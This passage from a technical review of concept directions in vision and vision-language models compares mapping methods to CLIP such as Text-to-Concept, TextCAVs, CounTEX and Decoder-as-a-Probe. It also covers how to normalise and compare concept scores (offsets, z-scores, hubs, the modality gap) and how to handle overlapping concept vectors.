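Huang and colleagues attribute their advantage over Text-to-Concept to fitting each vector separately instead of using one map for every concept, but this can't be the whole explanation. If both methods used ordinary projections, a constant term and the same images, fitting the concept's score directly by least squares would give exactly **G**ᵀ**t**, the direction that Text-to-Concept already provides. This is because the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's embedding, and least squares fits each of those numbers independently.

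The improvement must come from other differences, such as the labelled images, the selection of probe images and the use of cosines. The comparison may also be unfair to Text-to-Concept. Huang and colleagues describe it as mapping CLIP's features into the target model, which is the reverse of its main method. If they implemented it as described, the 70.0% is the result for the version that *Text-To-Concept* found less effective.

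### Which way should the map go?

*Text-To-Concept* reports that mapping text into the target model worked less well than mapping the model's activations to CLIP. This may be because CLIP has fewer dimensions than most of the networks tested, and predicting 2,048 numbers from 512 is harder than the reverse. Nicolson and colleagues still get useful results by mapping text into the target model.

One reason is that **G** maps activations to embeddings, while **H** maps embeddings to activations. Suppose CLIP's embedding has two numbers, *s* for stripes and *l* for brightness, and the target model's activation is (*s* + *l*, *l*). A photograph with *s* = 2 and *l* = 3 has the embedding (2, 3) and the activation (5, 3). Both maps can be perfect here. **G** recovers *s* by subtracting the activation's second number from its first, and **H** adds the embedding's two numbers to get the activation's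 first number.

The text direction for stripes in CLIP is **t** = (1, 0). Mapping activations to CLIP gives the direction **G**ᵀ**t** = (1, −1), because *s* is the first number of the activation minus the second. Mapping the text direction to activations gives **Ht** = (1, 0), because adding one unit of stripes changes the activation by (1, 0). The two directions are 45 degrees apart, although neither map makes errors.

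A classifier's normal vector and a difference of means differ in the same way. Text-to-Concept's choice therefore suits scoring images, while TextCAVs' choice suits measuring a classifier's sensitivity. LG-CAV fits its vectors to scores, so they are closer in purpose to those of Text-to-Concept.

Kim, Oh and colleagues trained small non-linear networks to map to and from CLIP, and both maps made errors. Relative to the size of the correct vector, the error for ResNet-18 was 0.25 when mapping to CLIP and 0.33 when mapping from it. For ResNet-50, it was 0.22 and 0.23. The difference between the two directions was smaller for ResNet-50, even though its last activation has four times as many numbers as ResNet-18's. This suggests that CLIP's smaller number of dimensions isn't the main problem, although errors in two different spaces aren't strictly comparable, and a linear map may behave differently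 from a non-linear one.

These errors were also measured only on images. Text-to-Concept applies its map only to image activations, the kind of input it was fitted to, and compares the result with text inside CLIP, where the modality gap has its usual effects. TextCAVs applies its map to text embeddings, so accuracy on images is less informative about how well its map works.

| Method | What it fits | What it assumes |
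|---|---|---|
| Text-to-Concept | One map from activations to CLIP | The relevant part of CLIP's embedding is roughly an affine function of the activation |
| TextCAVs | Linear maps in both directions | A map that works for images also puts texts in the right place |
| LG-CAV | One vector per concept | Some direction in the target model can reproduce CLIP's scores |

All three also assume that CLIP recognises the concept, and each can inherit CLIP's mistakes about it.

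### CounTEX: changing an activation inside CLIP's space

CounTEX, which Kim, Oh and colleagues published in 2023, produces *counterfactual explanations*. It estimates how much of each concept one would have to add to or remove from an image to change the class a classifier predicts.

CounTEX maps the image's activation into CLIP's space, adds a weighted sum of prompt-difference directions and maps the result back:

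**a**′ = *H*(*G*(**a**) + *w*₁**v**₁ + *w*₂**v**₂ + …)

The classifier's last layer then makes a prediction from **a**′. The method adjusts the weights until the prediction changes to the chosen class, with penalties for large changes and for using many concepts. The final weights are the explanation. For example, a large positive weight on "water" means that adding water would help change the prediction.

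Here *G* and *H* are small neural networks, each with three hidden layers. Kim, Oh and colleagues first train each network separately to match image embeddings. They then train both together with a cycle loss, which minimizes how much an activation changes when it is mapped to CLIP's space and back. Otherwise the mapping itself might change the prediction, and the explanation would attribute that change to the concepts.

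Because *H* isn't linear, the same step in CLIP's space can produce different changes in the target model for different images. CounTEX therefore has a fixed direction for "striped" in CLIP but not in the target model. A nonlinear map may be more accurate, but it no longer allows a simple comparison between a single vector and the classifier's gradient.

Kim, Oh and colleagues tested the explanations against lists of attributes for animals and birds. When the method changed a prediction from "zebra" to "polar bear", for instance, attributes found only in polar bears should have had higher weights than those found only in zebras. For a ResNet-50 trained on animals, the AUROC was 0.73 with text directions and 0.58 with directions from images the researchers had collected with a search engine. For birds, the scores were 0.73 and 0.68 respectively.

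This is a good test of whether the weights agree with what people know about the animals. It is less clear whether the weights describe the classifier, which might distinguish zebras from polar bears by grass and snow. An explanation that correctly identified these backgrounds would get credit for them only if they were on the attribute list.

### Doing without CLIP

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object that methods based on CLIP interpret a classifier through CLIP's measure of similarity. They also warn that these methods can transfer CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to rely on words written in a picture.

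This objection is stronger for LG-CAV than for Text-to-Concept. LG-CAV trains directly on CLIP's scores, including any that written words have distorted. Text-to-Concept doesn't run CLIP's image encoder on new images, so a written word can affect the score only if it affects the target model's activation. But CLIP still determines which concepts are close to each other.

Sammani and colleagues replace CLIP with a text encoder that has never processed images. They embed a prompt for each of the classifier's classes and train a small non-linear network to map the classifier's activations into the same space. The network is trained to reproduce the classifier's output. If the classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of "goldfish" and 10% of "tench", the similarities between the mapped activation and the class prompts should produce the same probabilities. So the method needs images and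 class names, but no image labels.

Any other word can then be compared with a mapped activation. Sammani and colleagues used 20,000 common English words as concepts for a bottleneck model. They also used the text encoder to set the weight between each concept and each class, based on the similarity between the word and the class name. A ResNet-50 converted in this way reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original model. The best earlier bottleneck model based on CLIP's own ResNet-50 reached 72.9%.

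The impressive accuracy is only weak evidence that the concept scores are correct. Sammani and colleagues show that the concepts enter the calculation only through a matrix that compares the dimensions of the text space with each other. If this matrix is the identity, the concepts cancel out and the original classifier remains. A large set of words whose vectors are spread evenly in all directions would give a multiple of the identity, even if the words were unrelated to the pictures.

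The method may also infer a concept from the predicted class rather than from what the image shows. If the text encoder placed "striped" near "zebra", a photograph that the classifier recognises as a zebra would get a high score for "striped" even if no stripes were visible. Sammani and colleagues removed class names and their synonyms from the concept list, which prevents the most obvious shortcuts but not this one. CLIP-based maps can make similar mistakes, but CLIP has at least learned from captions in which "striped" describes things other than zebras.

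### Using a generative model's own answers

A *generative vision-language model* answers questions in sentences. Its image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors called visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the question. These models already connect pictures with words, so they may not need CLIP's text encoder to supply directions.

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, obtain directions from a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" They keep the question fixed and measure how the language model's output changes when the visual tokens of the object change slightly. This gives a matrix **J**, called the Jacobian, which they average over several images. They average the object's visual tokens too, which gives a single activation **a**. The approximate score for a word is then

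(**J**ᵀ**u**) · (**a** − **a**₀)

where **u** is the vector the language model uses to score that word as its next output, and **a**₀ is the average activation over the images. The concept direction is **J**ᵀ**u**, so changing the word from "yellow" to "red" gives a new direction without new images. This resembles **G**ᵀ**t** in Text-to-Concept, except that the matrix comes from the model's own calculation of the answer and not from a fit to CLIP.

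de Senneville and colleagues compared these directions with ordinary linear probes in Qwen3-VL-4B, a small generative model. In the reading test, each method had to choose between four colours. In the steering test, the researchers added the difference between two colour directions to the object's visual tokens and checked whether the model then named the new colour.

| Method | Images per colour | Correct reading | Successful steering |
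|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 16 | 55.0% | 26.0% |
| Linear probe | 256 | not reported | 57.0% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 1 | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 16 | 72.5% | 83.5% |

The method also worked for colours other than the four used to estimate the matrix, but less accurately. It chose the correct one of 27 such colours 51.2% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the model itself. Steering towards these colours succeeded only 25.2% of the time.

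The method has an advantage in the steering test because its directions are based on the gradient of the model's answer. A direction that only made the model more likely to output the word "red" would also succeed. To reduce this problem, de Senneville and colleagues steered with a different question from the one used to find the direction. They also measured side effects, setting each method to a strength at which 40% of attempts succeeded. Across many attributes, their directions changed the model's name for the object 4.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for linear probes. This makes it more likely that the directions represent the attribute itself.

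With open questions, the linear approximation's highest-scoring word matched the model's actual answer only about a third of the time, although many mismatches were near misses, such as "vehicle" for "car". Open questions also work only for words that the model represents as a single unit.

How well the method works without labels depends on the question. For open questions about colour or material, random images worked slightly better than images selected by their labels. For yes-or-no questions about hundreds of attributes, random images lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 66.7%, because they rarely showed the attribute. The method also uses a mask that marks the object in each image, and without it, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell to 70.6%.

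### Steering images with vectors made from text

Many generative vision-language models start from a language model that has been trained on text alone. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses this shared history. The researchers find a direction in the original language model and add it to the activations of the vision-language model at the same layer:

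**a**′ = **a** + α**v**

where α sets the strength. They can add it to the activations for the image, for the text or for both.

In one demonstration, PaliGemma 2 described a yellow-orange picture while a direction for "red" from the language model Gemma 2 was added to its image activations. At a strength of about 25, the model still called the picture yellow-orange. At 50 it answered orange, and at 75 red. So a direction found without any images affected how the model described a picture.

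To find vectors for broader concepts, they wrote 20 short sentences for each concept and marked the relevant word, such as "three" in "There are three apples". The simplest method subtracts the average activation at the other words in these sentences from the average at the marked words. This is a difference of means with words in place of images. This method improved accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points across the test datasets, compared with 3.9 points for a linear probe's weights and 1.0 point for adding instructions to the prompt. The largest improvement was in counting simple shapes, where one model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%.

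The vectors themselves need no labelled images, but the reported improvements relied on labelled data. The researchers chose the layer and strength using 500 to 600 labelled visual questions for each type of task. They used another 25 to 50 from most of the new datasets to decide whether to change the image activations, the text activations or both.

Better counting also doesn't prove that the vector represents counting. The marked words were numbers, so the vector may partly represent "a number comes here" and make the model more likely to answer with a number. Testing random vectors of the same length, with the same search for the best layer and strength, would show how much of the improvement depends on the direction.

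## How can projections onto different concepts be compared?

A photograph can have a cosine of 0.25 with both the "dog" prompt and the "outdoors" prompt without the two concepts being equally present. If most photographs have a cosine of about 0.20 with the "dog" prompt, 0.25 is good evidence of a dog. But if nearly all photographs have a cosine of about 0.24 with the "outdoors" prompt, 0.25 is weak evidence of an outdoor scene.

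An image and a text that correctly describes it can have a cosine far below 1. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) compared CIFAR-10 photographs with the names of their correct classes, and the most common cosines were around 0.25. The class names had cosines of around 0.75 with a large collection of mostly unrelated texts.

### The usual score for a prompt

To interpret a score, one needs to know what the prompt usually scores. A *reference set*, which is a pool of unlabelled images, provides an estimate. Let **m** be the average embedding of these images and **t** the text direction. The average score is

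mean(**t** · **x**) = **t** · mean(**x**) = **m** · **t**

because a dot product with a fixed vector is a weighted sum, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. This average is the *per-prompt offset*.

A single image's score differs from the offset by **t** · (**x** − **m**). The average square of this difference is the variance of the scores:

mean((**t** · (**x** − **m**))²) = **t**ᵀ**St**

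The *spread* of the scores is their standard deviation, √(**t**ᵀ**St**), where **S** is the covariance matrix of the image embeddings. This matrix contains the variance of each number in the embeddings and the covariance of each pair of numbers. Once **m** and **S** are known, finding the offset and spread of a new prompt takes only a little arithmetic.

The *z-score* expresses an image's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average:

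*z* = (**t** · **x** − **m** · **t**) / √(**t**ᵀ**St**)

As a simplified example, suppose the direction for "dog" is (1, 0) and the direction for "outdoors" is (0, 1). The average image is (0.20, 0.24), and the two numbers have variances of 0.0004 and 0.0001. (A real embedding has many more numbers, but they don't matter here because both directions are zero in them.) The offsets are then 0.20 for "dog" and 0.24 for "outdoors", and the spreads are 0.02 and 0.01. The photograph that scores 0.25 for both has these z-scores:

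- "dog": (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.02 = 2.5
- "outdoors": (0.25 − 0.24) / 0.01 = 1.0

Projections onto concept directions of length one can still differ in offset and spread, because CLIP's image embeddings do not average zero and vary more in some directions than in others. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) shows both properties in embeddings of COCO photographs, taken before CLIP scales them to length one. The average embedding was 0.94 times as far from zero as a typical embedding was from the average. Some of the numbers in the embeddings varied much more than others, and many were correlated.

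The content of the reference images matters much more than their number, which is rarely a problem. With a spread of 0.02 and 1,000 images, the estimated offset has a standard error of only about 0.0006.

### A z-score measures how unusual an image is

Suppose the reference set contains only photographs of dogs, which score 0.26 on average for "dog" with the same spread of 0.02. The photograph's z-score is now (0.25 − 0.26) / 0.02 = −0.5. It contains as much of a dog as before, but it scores slightly lower than the average dog photograph.

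The same thing happens with mixed reference sets. Imagine a perfect detector that gives a score of 1 to every photograph with the concept and 0 to every other. If a fraction *p* of the reference images show the concept, the average score is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A photograph with the concept therefore has the z-score

(1 − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = √((1 − *p*) / *p*)

If 2% of the reference images show a dog and 50% show an outdoor scene, a photograph of a dog in a park has a z-score of 7 for "dog" and 1 for "outdoors", although it clearly shows both. The z-scores of 2.5 and 1.0 in the earlier example could also differ because one concept is rarer in the reference images.

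Z-scores can show what distinguishes a picture from the others, but not which concept it contains more of. It isn't even clear what equal amounts of "dog" and "outdoors" would be. One could compare the probability that each concept is present, but turning scores into reliable probabilities normally requires labelled images of each concept.

A *percentile*, the share of reference images with a lower score, has the same limitation. The dog in the park would be in the top 2% for "dog" but only in the top half for "outdoors". Z-scores can be converted to percentiles if the scores follow a normal distribution, in which case 2.5 corresponds to the 99.4th percentile and 1.0 to the 84th. If the scores instead form a large group of low values and a small group of high ones, as they may well do for "dog", it is better to count the images directly. Percentiles also don't distinguish between scores that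 are higher than every reference score. If no reference image scores above 0.27, scores of 0.28 and 0.35 are both at the 100th percentile.

A narrow reference set is sometimes the right choice. Goodge and colleagues wanted to find anomalies, meaning images that belong to none of a set of known classes, so they compared each image's score for a class name with the scores of labelled images from that class. A very low z-score for "dog" then means that the image would be unusual for a dog photograph.

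### Prompts that score high with every image

In *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023) wanted to choose good templates for a dataset without using labels, but offsets skewed the ranking. For each template, they took each image's highest score across all the classes and averaged these scores over the images. Several templates containing the word "person" ranked in the top ten for both ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, although the classes in both datasets have little to do with people.

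They suggest two reasons: words for people are common in the captions that contrastive models learn from, and many photographs of places have people in them. To correct for both, they measured each prompt's offset on 20,000 images from LAION-400M and again on the dataset they wanted to classify, then subtracted the average of the two offsets.

Subtracting the LAION offset changed the correlation between words' frequency in LAION-400M captions and their average scores on ImageNet images from 0.09 to −0.03. The correction worked, but a correlation of 0.09 means that word frequency accounted for less than 1% of the variation in average scores, so most of the differences between offsets must have other causes.

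One of those causes is the content of the reference images. If many of them contain people, "person" has a high offset partly because it is often a correct description. Subtracting this offset makes sense when choosing templates for classifying places, but when the aim is to measure concepts, it can give a photograph with a person in it a score near zero for "person".

*CARPRT* (2026) tested the same kind of correction on two ways of weighting templates. Subtracting either offset improved an earlier method, and subtracting both improved it most. *CARPRT*'s own method, which gives a template different weights for different classes, worked well without correction, and subtracting only the test-image offset made it slightly worse.

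Converting projections to z-scores, by subtracting each concept's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, can change which concept ranks highest in an image. It doesn't change the order of images for a single concept, so it isn't needed to sort photographs by "dog" alone.

### Images that score high with every prompt

Some images score higher than others with almost any text, and this affects how images rank for a concept. Suppose photograph A scores 0.25 for "dog" and averages 0.20 over many unrelated texts, while photograph B scores 0.24 for "dog" and averages 0.16. A ranks higher for "dog", but its score is only 0.05 above its average, while B's is 0.08 above.

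An image's average score over many texts is **x** · **t̄**, where **t̄** is the average text embedding. Centring both the images and the texts removes this average and the per-prompt offset together:

(**x** − **m**) · (**t** − **t̄**) = **x** · **t** − **m** · **t** − **x** · **t̄** + **m** · **t̄**

The last term is the same for every image and prompt. Centring doesn't correct for differences in spread.

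Canizales and colleagues use the cosines between centred embeddings as "concept strengths". They treat the sign as the concept's polarity, so an explanation might contain "Forest (+)" or "Industrial (−)". By the formula above, the sign depends on whether the image is above or below average for that concept among the images used to compute **m**. A photograph of a small factory could get a negative sign for "industrial" if most of those images showed larger factories.

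Goodge and colleagues found that an image's tendency to score high or low with all text causes errors in anomaly detection. They measured each image's average similarity to 1,850 names from ImageNet, most of which are unrelated to any given image. Anomalies with a high average were more likely to be mistaken for normal images, and normal images with a low average were more likely to be mistaken for anomalies.

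Their correction starts with the ten dictionary entries closest to the image. It computes a z-score for each of them, again using labelled images of the normal class as the reference set, and averages the ten. The anomaly score is then

−*z*(class name) + 0.5 × mean *z*(ten closest entries)

This raised the AUC from 97.8% to 99.1% with one CIFAR-10 class as normal, and from 82.6% to 89.4% with 20 normal classes from CIFAR-100. With one normal class, the z-score for the class name ranks images in the same order as the raw cosine, so the improvement must have come from the dictionary. The method needs labelled normal images, but a label-free version could take its averages and spreads from an unlabelled reference set. *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning* (2024) also uses an image's scores for auxiliary prompts to adjust its score for a text.

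### Hubs in image search

The problem is easiest to see when CLIP searches a collection for the photograph that best matches a caption. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, found that one COCO photograph was the top result for 162 captions, although only a few captions belonged to it. An item that is the top result for far too many queries is called a *hub*.

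They estimate a correction for each image **x** from a reference set of captions:

*b*(**x**) = α × (the average of the image's *k* highest scores with these captions)

One method subtracts a correction, *b*(**x**), from the image's score for every new query. The correction uses only the image's *k* highest caption scores, so it depends on the captions most similar to the image. A picture of a surfer, for example, might have an ordinary average score over all captions but rank first for nearly every caption about the sea.

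The table shows how often CLIP's top result was the correct photograph. Flickr30k is another collection of captioned photographs.

| Reference captions | Searching COCO | Searching Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.4% | 58.8% |
| From COCO | 37.5% | 63.7% |
| From Flickr30k | 33.5% | 64.6% |

Captions from the other collection helped too, but for COCO the gain was less than half as large. One COCO photograph came first for 162 captions before the correction, and none came first for more than 48 after it. Models that had already been trained further on the same collection gained less. One large model improved by only 0.4 percentage points on COCO.

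Chowdhury and colleagues also searched for people in 23 occupations with gender-neutral captions such as "the supervisor and their computer". The share of men among CLIP's top six results was on average 35 percentage points higher than the share of women, although the collection had equal numbers of both. The correction reduced this gap to 7 points and raised the share of searches whose top result showed the right occupation from 56.5% to 69.6%. This suggests that hubs also distort searches for a single concept. However, the method isn't entirely label-free, because the researchers chose α and *k* using images paired with their correct captions.

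### Which score allows which comparison?

| Score | What it corrects | What it assumes | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Differences in the length of embeddings | Images have similar average scores over unrelated texts | One concept across images |
| Centred score | Per-prompt offset, and the image's own average if one also centres the texts | Concepts have similar spreads | One concept across images; roughly, several concepts in one image |
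| z-score | Per-prompt offset and spread | The reference set is suitable, and an average and a spread describe the scores well | How unusual several concepts are in one image; how unusual one concept is in different models |
| Percentile | Offset, spread and the shape of the distribution | The reference set is suitable and large | The same as a z-score |
| Softmax over a list | Anything that raises all of an image's scores equally | Exactly one concept on the list applies, and the offsets are equal | Competing concepts in one image |
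| Paired prompts | What the image has in common with both prompts | The second prompt is a fair contrast | One concept across images |
| Random or absent concepts | The general level of an image's scores | The baseline texts are similar in form and don't describe the image | Whether a concept stands out in an image; one concept across images |

**Softmax** percentages are harder to compare than they look, because each one depends on the other concepts in the list. With CLIP's final multiplier of 100, the photograph that scores 0.25 for both concepts gets 50% for "dog" and 50% for "outdoors". If someone adds "animal" to the list and it scores 0.26, "animal" gets 58% and the other two drop to 21% each, although their scores haven't changed.

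Softmax also magnifies differences between offsets. The average image in the example scores 0.20 for "dog" and 0.24 for "outdoors". Multiplying the difference of 0.04 by 100 gives 4, and e⁴ is about 55, so "outdoors" gets 98% of the probability. Softmax therefore works best for mutually exclusive concepts with similar offsets, such as two breeds of dog.

**Paired prompts** also have an offset, **m** · (**t**₊ − **t**₀). If images average 0.20 for "a dog" and 0.22 for "an object", the average difference is −0.02, so a photograph with a difference of −0.005 is above average for "dog" despite the negative sign. Replacing **t** with **t**₊ − **t**₀ in the formulas above gives a z-score for the prompt difference, which also removes the effect of the length of **t**₊ − **t**₀.

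Comparing models requires the same reference images for each. A cosine of 0.25 can mean different things in two models because their offsets and spreads differ. (Gaussian alignment in LG-CAV deals with a similar mismatch.) Z-scores correct for these differences, but they can't show which model represents the concept better. Standardisation gives every model's scores an average of 0 and a spread of 1, even if the model can't recognise dogs, so a z-score of 2.5 may reflect a dog in one model and noise in another.

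None of these scores corrects for how prominent an object is in the picture. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) finds that CLIP concentrates on the most noticeable objects. The categories it recognised worst were mostly inconspicuous things that accompany other objects. A bicycle behind a large dog may get a low score even if a person would notice it at once, so comparing concept scores within one image partly measures which concept is most prominent.

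### Random directions and absent concepts

Prompts of the same form about randomly chosen things make a fairer baseline than random vectors, which are too easy to beat. In a space with 512 dimensions, the cosine between an image and a random direction has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A prompt about something that isn't in the picture might score 0.20, which is 4.5 standard deviations above that average. Beating random vectors therefore shows that a prompt is more like an image than noise is, but not that it describes the picture.

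Concepts known to be absent from an image are an even better control. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) used them in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* to study how a question changes a generative model's activations for an image. They generated images of coloured shapes and used labels to find a direction for each colour and shape, but the same control works for directions derived from text.

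In one experiment, each picture contained two overlapping shapes, and the prompt asked the model to describe either the front one or the back one. Asking about the front shape increased the projections onto its colour and shape. Projections onto colours and shapes that weren't in the picture stayed nearly the same, so the prompt did not raise every projection.

The baseline can change with the prompt. Song and colleagues found that a prompt about shape, compared with one about colour, increased the projection onto each object's actual shape and lowered the projections onto absent shapes. The difference between the projections onto actual and absent shapes therefore grew by more than the projection onto the actual shape did.

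Finding out which concepts are absent from an ordinary photograph requires looking at it. A long list of unrelated texts, like Goodge and colleagues' dictionary, is a practical substitute for concepts known to be absent, because almost none of its entries will apply to any one photograph.

### How closing the modality gap can create hubs

A class prompt can also become a hub, attracting images that belong to other classes. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) reports that CLIP predicts some ImageNet classes much more often than others, and that its predictions of those classes are often wrong. The paper attributes this largely to confusion between similar classes, which subtracting an offset wouldn't necessarily fix.

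In September 2026, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, showed that an attempt to bring images and texts closer together can make hubs much worse. They used the gap vector **g** = **m** − **t̄** to shift the two kinds of embedding towards each other:

**x**′ = **x** − α**g**

**t**′ = **t** + α**g**

At α = 0.5, the average image and the average text coincide. Multiplying out the new score gives

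**x**′ · **t**′ = **x** · **t** + α **x** · **g** − α **g** · **t** − α²‖**g**‖²

For a given image, only the term −α **g** · **t** adds a different amount to each prompt's score. Sato and colleagues call −**g** · **t** the class's bias. Substituting **g** = **m** − **t̄** shows what it consists of:

−**g** · **t** = **t̄** · **t** − **m** · **t**

So the shift subtracts part of the per-prompt offset, which may be useful, but it also rewards prompts for being similar to the average text. Suppose two prompts have the same offset, and their dot products with **t̄** are 0.80 and 0.70. At α = 0.5, the first gains 0.05 over the second for every image. In the earlier example, that is two and a half times the spread for "dog". (The formula is only approximate in practice, because Sato and colleagues scale the shifted embeddings to length one.)

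On ten image classification datasets, a small shift usually helped, but at α = 0.5 accuracy was on average 15.1 percentage points lower than with no shift. At the settings with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 predictions that had been correct became wrong. On average, 67% of these errors went to five classes in each dataset.

The formula predicted fairly well which classes would be hubs. The rank correlation between a class's bias and the number of images assigned to it averaged 0.74 at α = 0.5. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the bias from the scores, predictions on every dataset became less concentrated, and in most cases this recovered part of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that the bias causes the hubs.

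Centring the embeddings after the shift removed the effect almost completely. The difference between the best and worst accuracy over all values of α averaged 18.5 points without centring, and was at most 0.7 points on any dataset with it. This is expected because adding the same vector to every image embedding also adds it to their average, so subtracting the average removes it. A small difference remains because the embeddings are scaled to length one between the shift and the centring.

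The result therefore confirms where the damage came from, but it doesn't show that centring improves CLIP. When Sato and colleagues centred unshifted embeddings, accuracy fell by 4.2 points on a dataset of flower images and rose by 4.1 points on satellite images. With a generic prompt template instead of "a satellite photo of a {}", the gain on satellite images was 15.3 points.

They also tried a score that corrects for hubs among both images and prompts:

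2 **x** · **t** − *r*(**x**) − *r*(**t**)

Here *r*(**x**) is the image's average score with its ten closest prompts, and *r*(**t**) is the prompt's average score with its ten closest images. Scoring this way cut the average loss at α = 0.5 from 15.1 to 7.4 points. A larger CLIP model scored with ordinary cosines still lost 10.5 points.

Methods that reduce the gap through further training don't necessarily create hubs. One such method, CLIPRefine, raised accuracy on the Caltech101 set of object photographs from 85.7% to 87.1%, while its predictions became slightly more concentrated. Some classes in Caltech101 have many more images than others, so a perfect classifier's predictions would be concentrated too. Similarly, a concept that ranks first for most photographs in a collection may be a hub, or most of the photographs may show it.

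## What can be done when concept directions overlap?

Suppose the unit vectors **v**₁ and **v**₂ are the directions for "dog" and "wolf", and the cosine between them is 0.7. If a photograph of a dog, with no wolf in it, has the activation **a** = **v**₁, its projection is 1 onto the "dog" direction and 0.7 onto the "wolf" direction. The "wolf" score comes from the overlap between the two directions, not from a difference in scale, so adjusting for each concept's offset and spread won't fix it.

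### Solving for both concepts at once

If the activation is a sum of the two directions with unknown weights, **a** = *w*₁**v**₁ + *w*₂**v**₂, its dot products with the directions give two equations:

1 = *w*₁ + 0.7*w*₂

0.7 = 0.7*w*₁ + *w*₂

The only solution is *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, which is correct. With more concepts, one puts the cosines between all the directions in a matrix **K** and the projections in a list **p**, and solves **Kw** = **p**. For two concepts with cosine *c*, the first weight is

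*w*₁ = (*p*₁ − *c p*₂) / (1 − *c*²)

This weight is the dot product of the activation with a corrected direction, (**v**₁ − 0.7**v**₂) / 0.51, which is at right angles to "wolf" and about 44 degrees from "dog". As with the classifier's direction for stripes in the earlier example, the corrected direction is good for detection, but moving an activation along it would also make the image less wolf-like.

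The method assumes that activations are sums of this kind and that the list includes every concept that overlaps with the ones of interest. Suppose a photograph shows only a fox, and the "fox" direction has a cosine of 0.5 with both "dog" and "wolf". If "fox" isn't on the list, the projections onto "dog" and "wolf" are both 0.5, and the method gives each a weight of 0.29 even though neither animal is in the photograph.

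Nearly parallel directions cause a different problem. Because 1 − *c*² is then close to zero, a small change in one projection can change the weights a lot. Suppose "dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.99, so a photograph that contains only "dog" has projections of 1 and 0.99. If something else in the picture raises the second projection by 0.02, to 1.01, the weights change from (1, 0) to about (0.005, 1.005), and "puppy" replaces "dog". At a cosine of 0.7, the same change would give about (0.97, 0.04).

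If the activations contain random noise of equal strength in every direction, the standard deviation of a weight is 1/√(1 − *c*²) times that of a projection, where *c* is the cosine between the two concept directions. This factor is 1.4 at a cosine of 0.7, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. Merging two near-synonyms is usually better than trying to separate them.

### Overlapping vectors and co-occurring concepts

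The directions for dogs and wolves can overlap even though the two animals rarely appear in the same photograph. Sofas and televisions often appear in the same room, so their projections will be correlated across photographs even if their directions are at right angles. That correlation reflects real co-occurrence, and solving with the matrix of cosines does not change it.

When two concepts often appear together, directions estimated from examples can overlap. Suppose a beard changes the activation by (1, 0) and a necktie changes it by (0, 1). In a collection of portraits, half the people have beards. Of these, 80% wear a necktie, compared with 20% of the others. The difference of means for "beard" is then (1, 0.6), because neckties are 60 percentage points more common among people with beards. Likewise, the difference of means for "necktie" is (0.6, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.88,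 although the actual changes are at right angles.

Solving for the weights with these two directions makes the result worse. A man with a beard and no necktie has the activation (1, 0), so the correct weights are 1 for "beard" and 0 for "necktie". After the directions are scaled to length one, solving gives about 1.8 and −1.1 instead, because the calculation is only valid if the directions are correct, and these are contaminated.

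Erogullari and colleagues found this pattern in photographs of celebrities. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" often occur together and had similar CAVs, while the CAVs of concepts that seldom occur together, such as "mustache" and "makeup", tended to point in opposite directions. Text directions may overlap for the same reason. In Nguyen and colleagues' simplified model of CLIP, a word's embedding points towards the average of the images whose captions contain it, and that average includes whatever else those images show.

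### Pulling the directions apart

To remove this overlap, Erogullari and colleagues train the CAVs for all the concepts together and add a penalty to the usual loss:

α ‖**CC**ᵀ − **I**‖²

Each row of **C** is one CAV, so **CC**ᵀ contains the cosines between them. **I** has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero when all the CAVs are at right angles to one another, and α sets its strength.

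In the portrait example, the perpendicular vectors closest to (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the correct directions. But if the true directions for "dog" and "wolf" overlap, making them perpendicular moves each one 22 degrees away from its true direction, and the photograph of a dog would score 0.93 for "dog" and 0.38 for "wolf". So making directions perpendicular helps when co-occurrence has contaminated them, and solving for the weights helps when the correct directions overlap. The cosines alone don't show which case applies.

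The method needs every training image to be labelled for the presence or absence of every concept. The celebrity photographs have such labels for 40 attributes. One could make a set of text directions perpendicular without any images, but would need labelled images to check whether the directions still detected their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues monitored the AUC during training to check this for their own directions.

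In their tests on two networks, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular with little loss in average AUC. The effect varied between concepts, with "pale skin" becoming easier to detect and "young" becoming harder. When α was very large, the average AUC dropped sharply, because the penalty outweighed the goal of detecting the concepts.

They also added the "necktie" direction to an image generator's activations. In their examples, the ordinary CAV gave people moustaches and eyeglasses as well as neckties, while the perpendicular CAV added neckties with much less of this side effect.

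For a more controlled test, they put timestamps on 40% of the pictures of blond people but only 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use the timestamp. They also put a white box in half of the pictures with a timestamp and in 10% of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations made the network slightly more accurate on pictures with timestamps, but much less accurate on clean ones. When they removed the perpendicular direction instead, the network did well on both.

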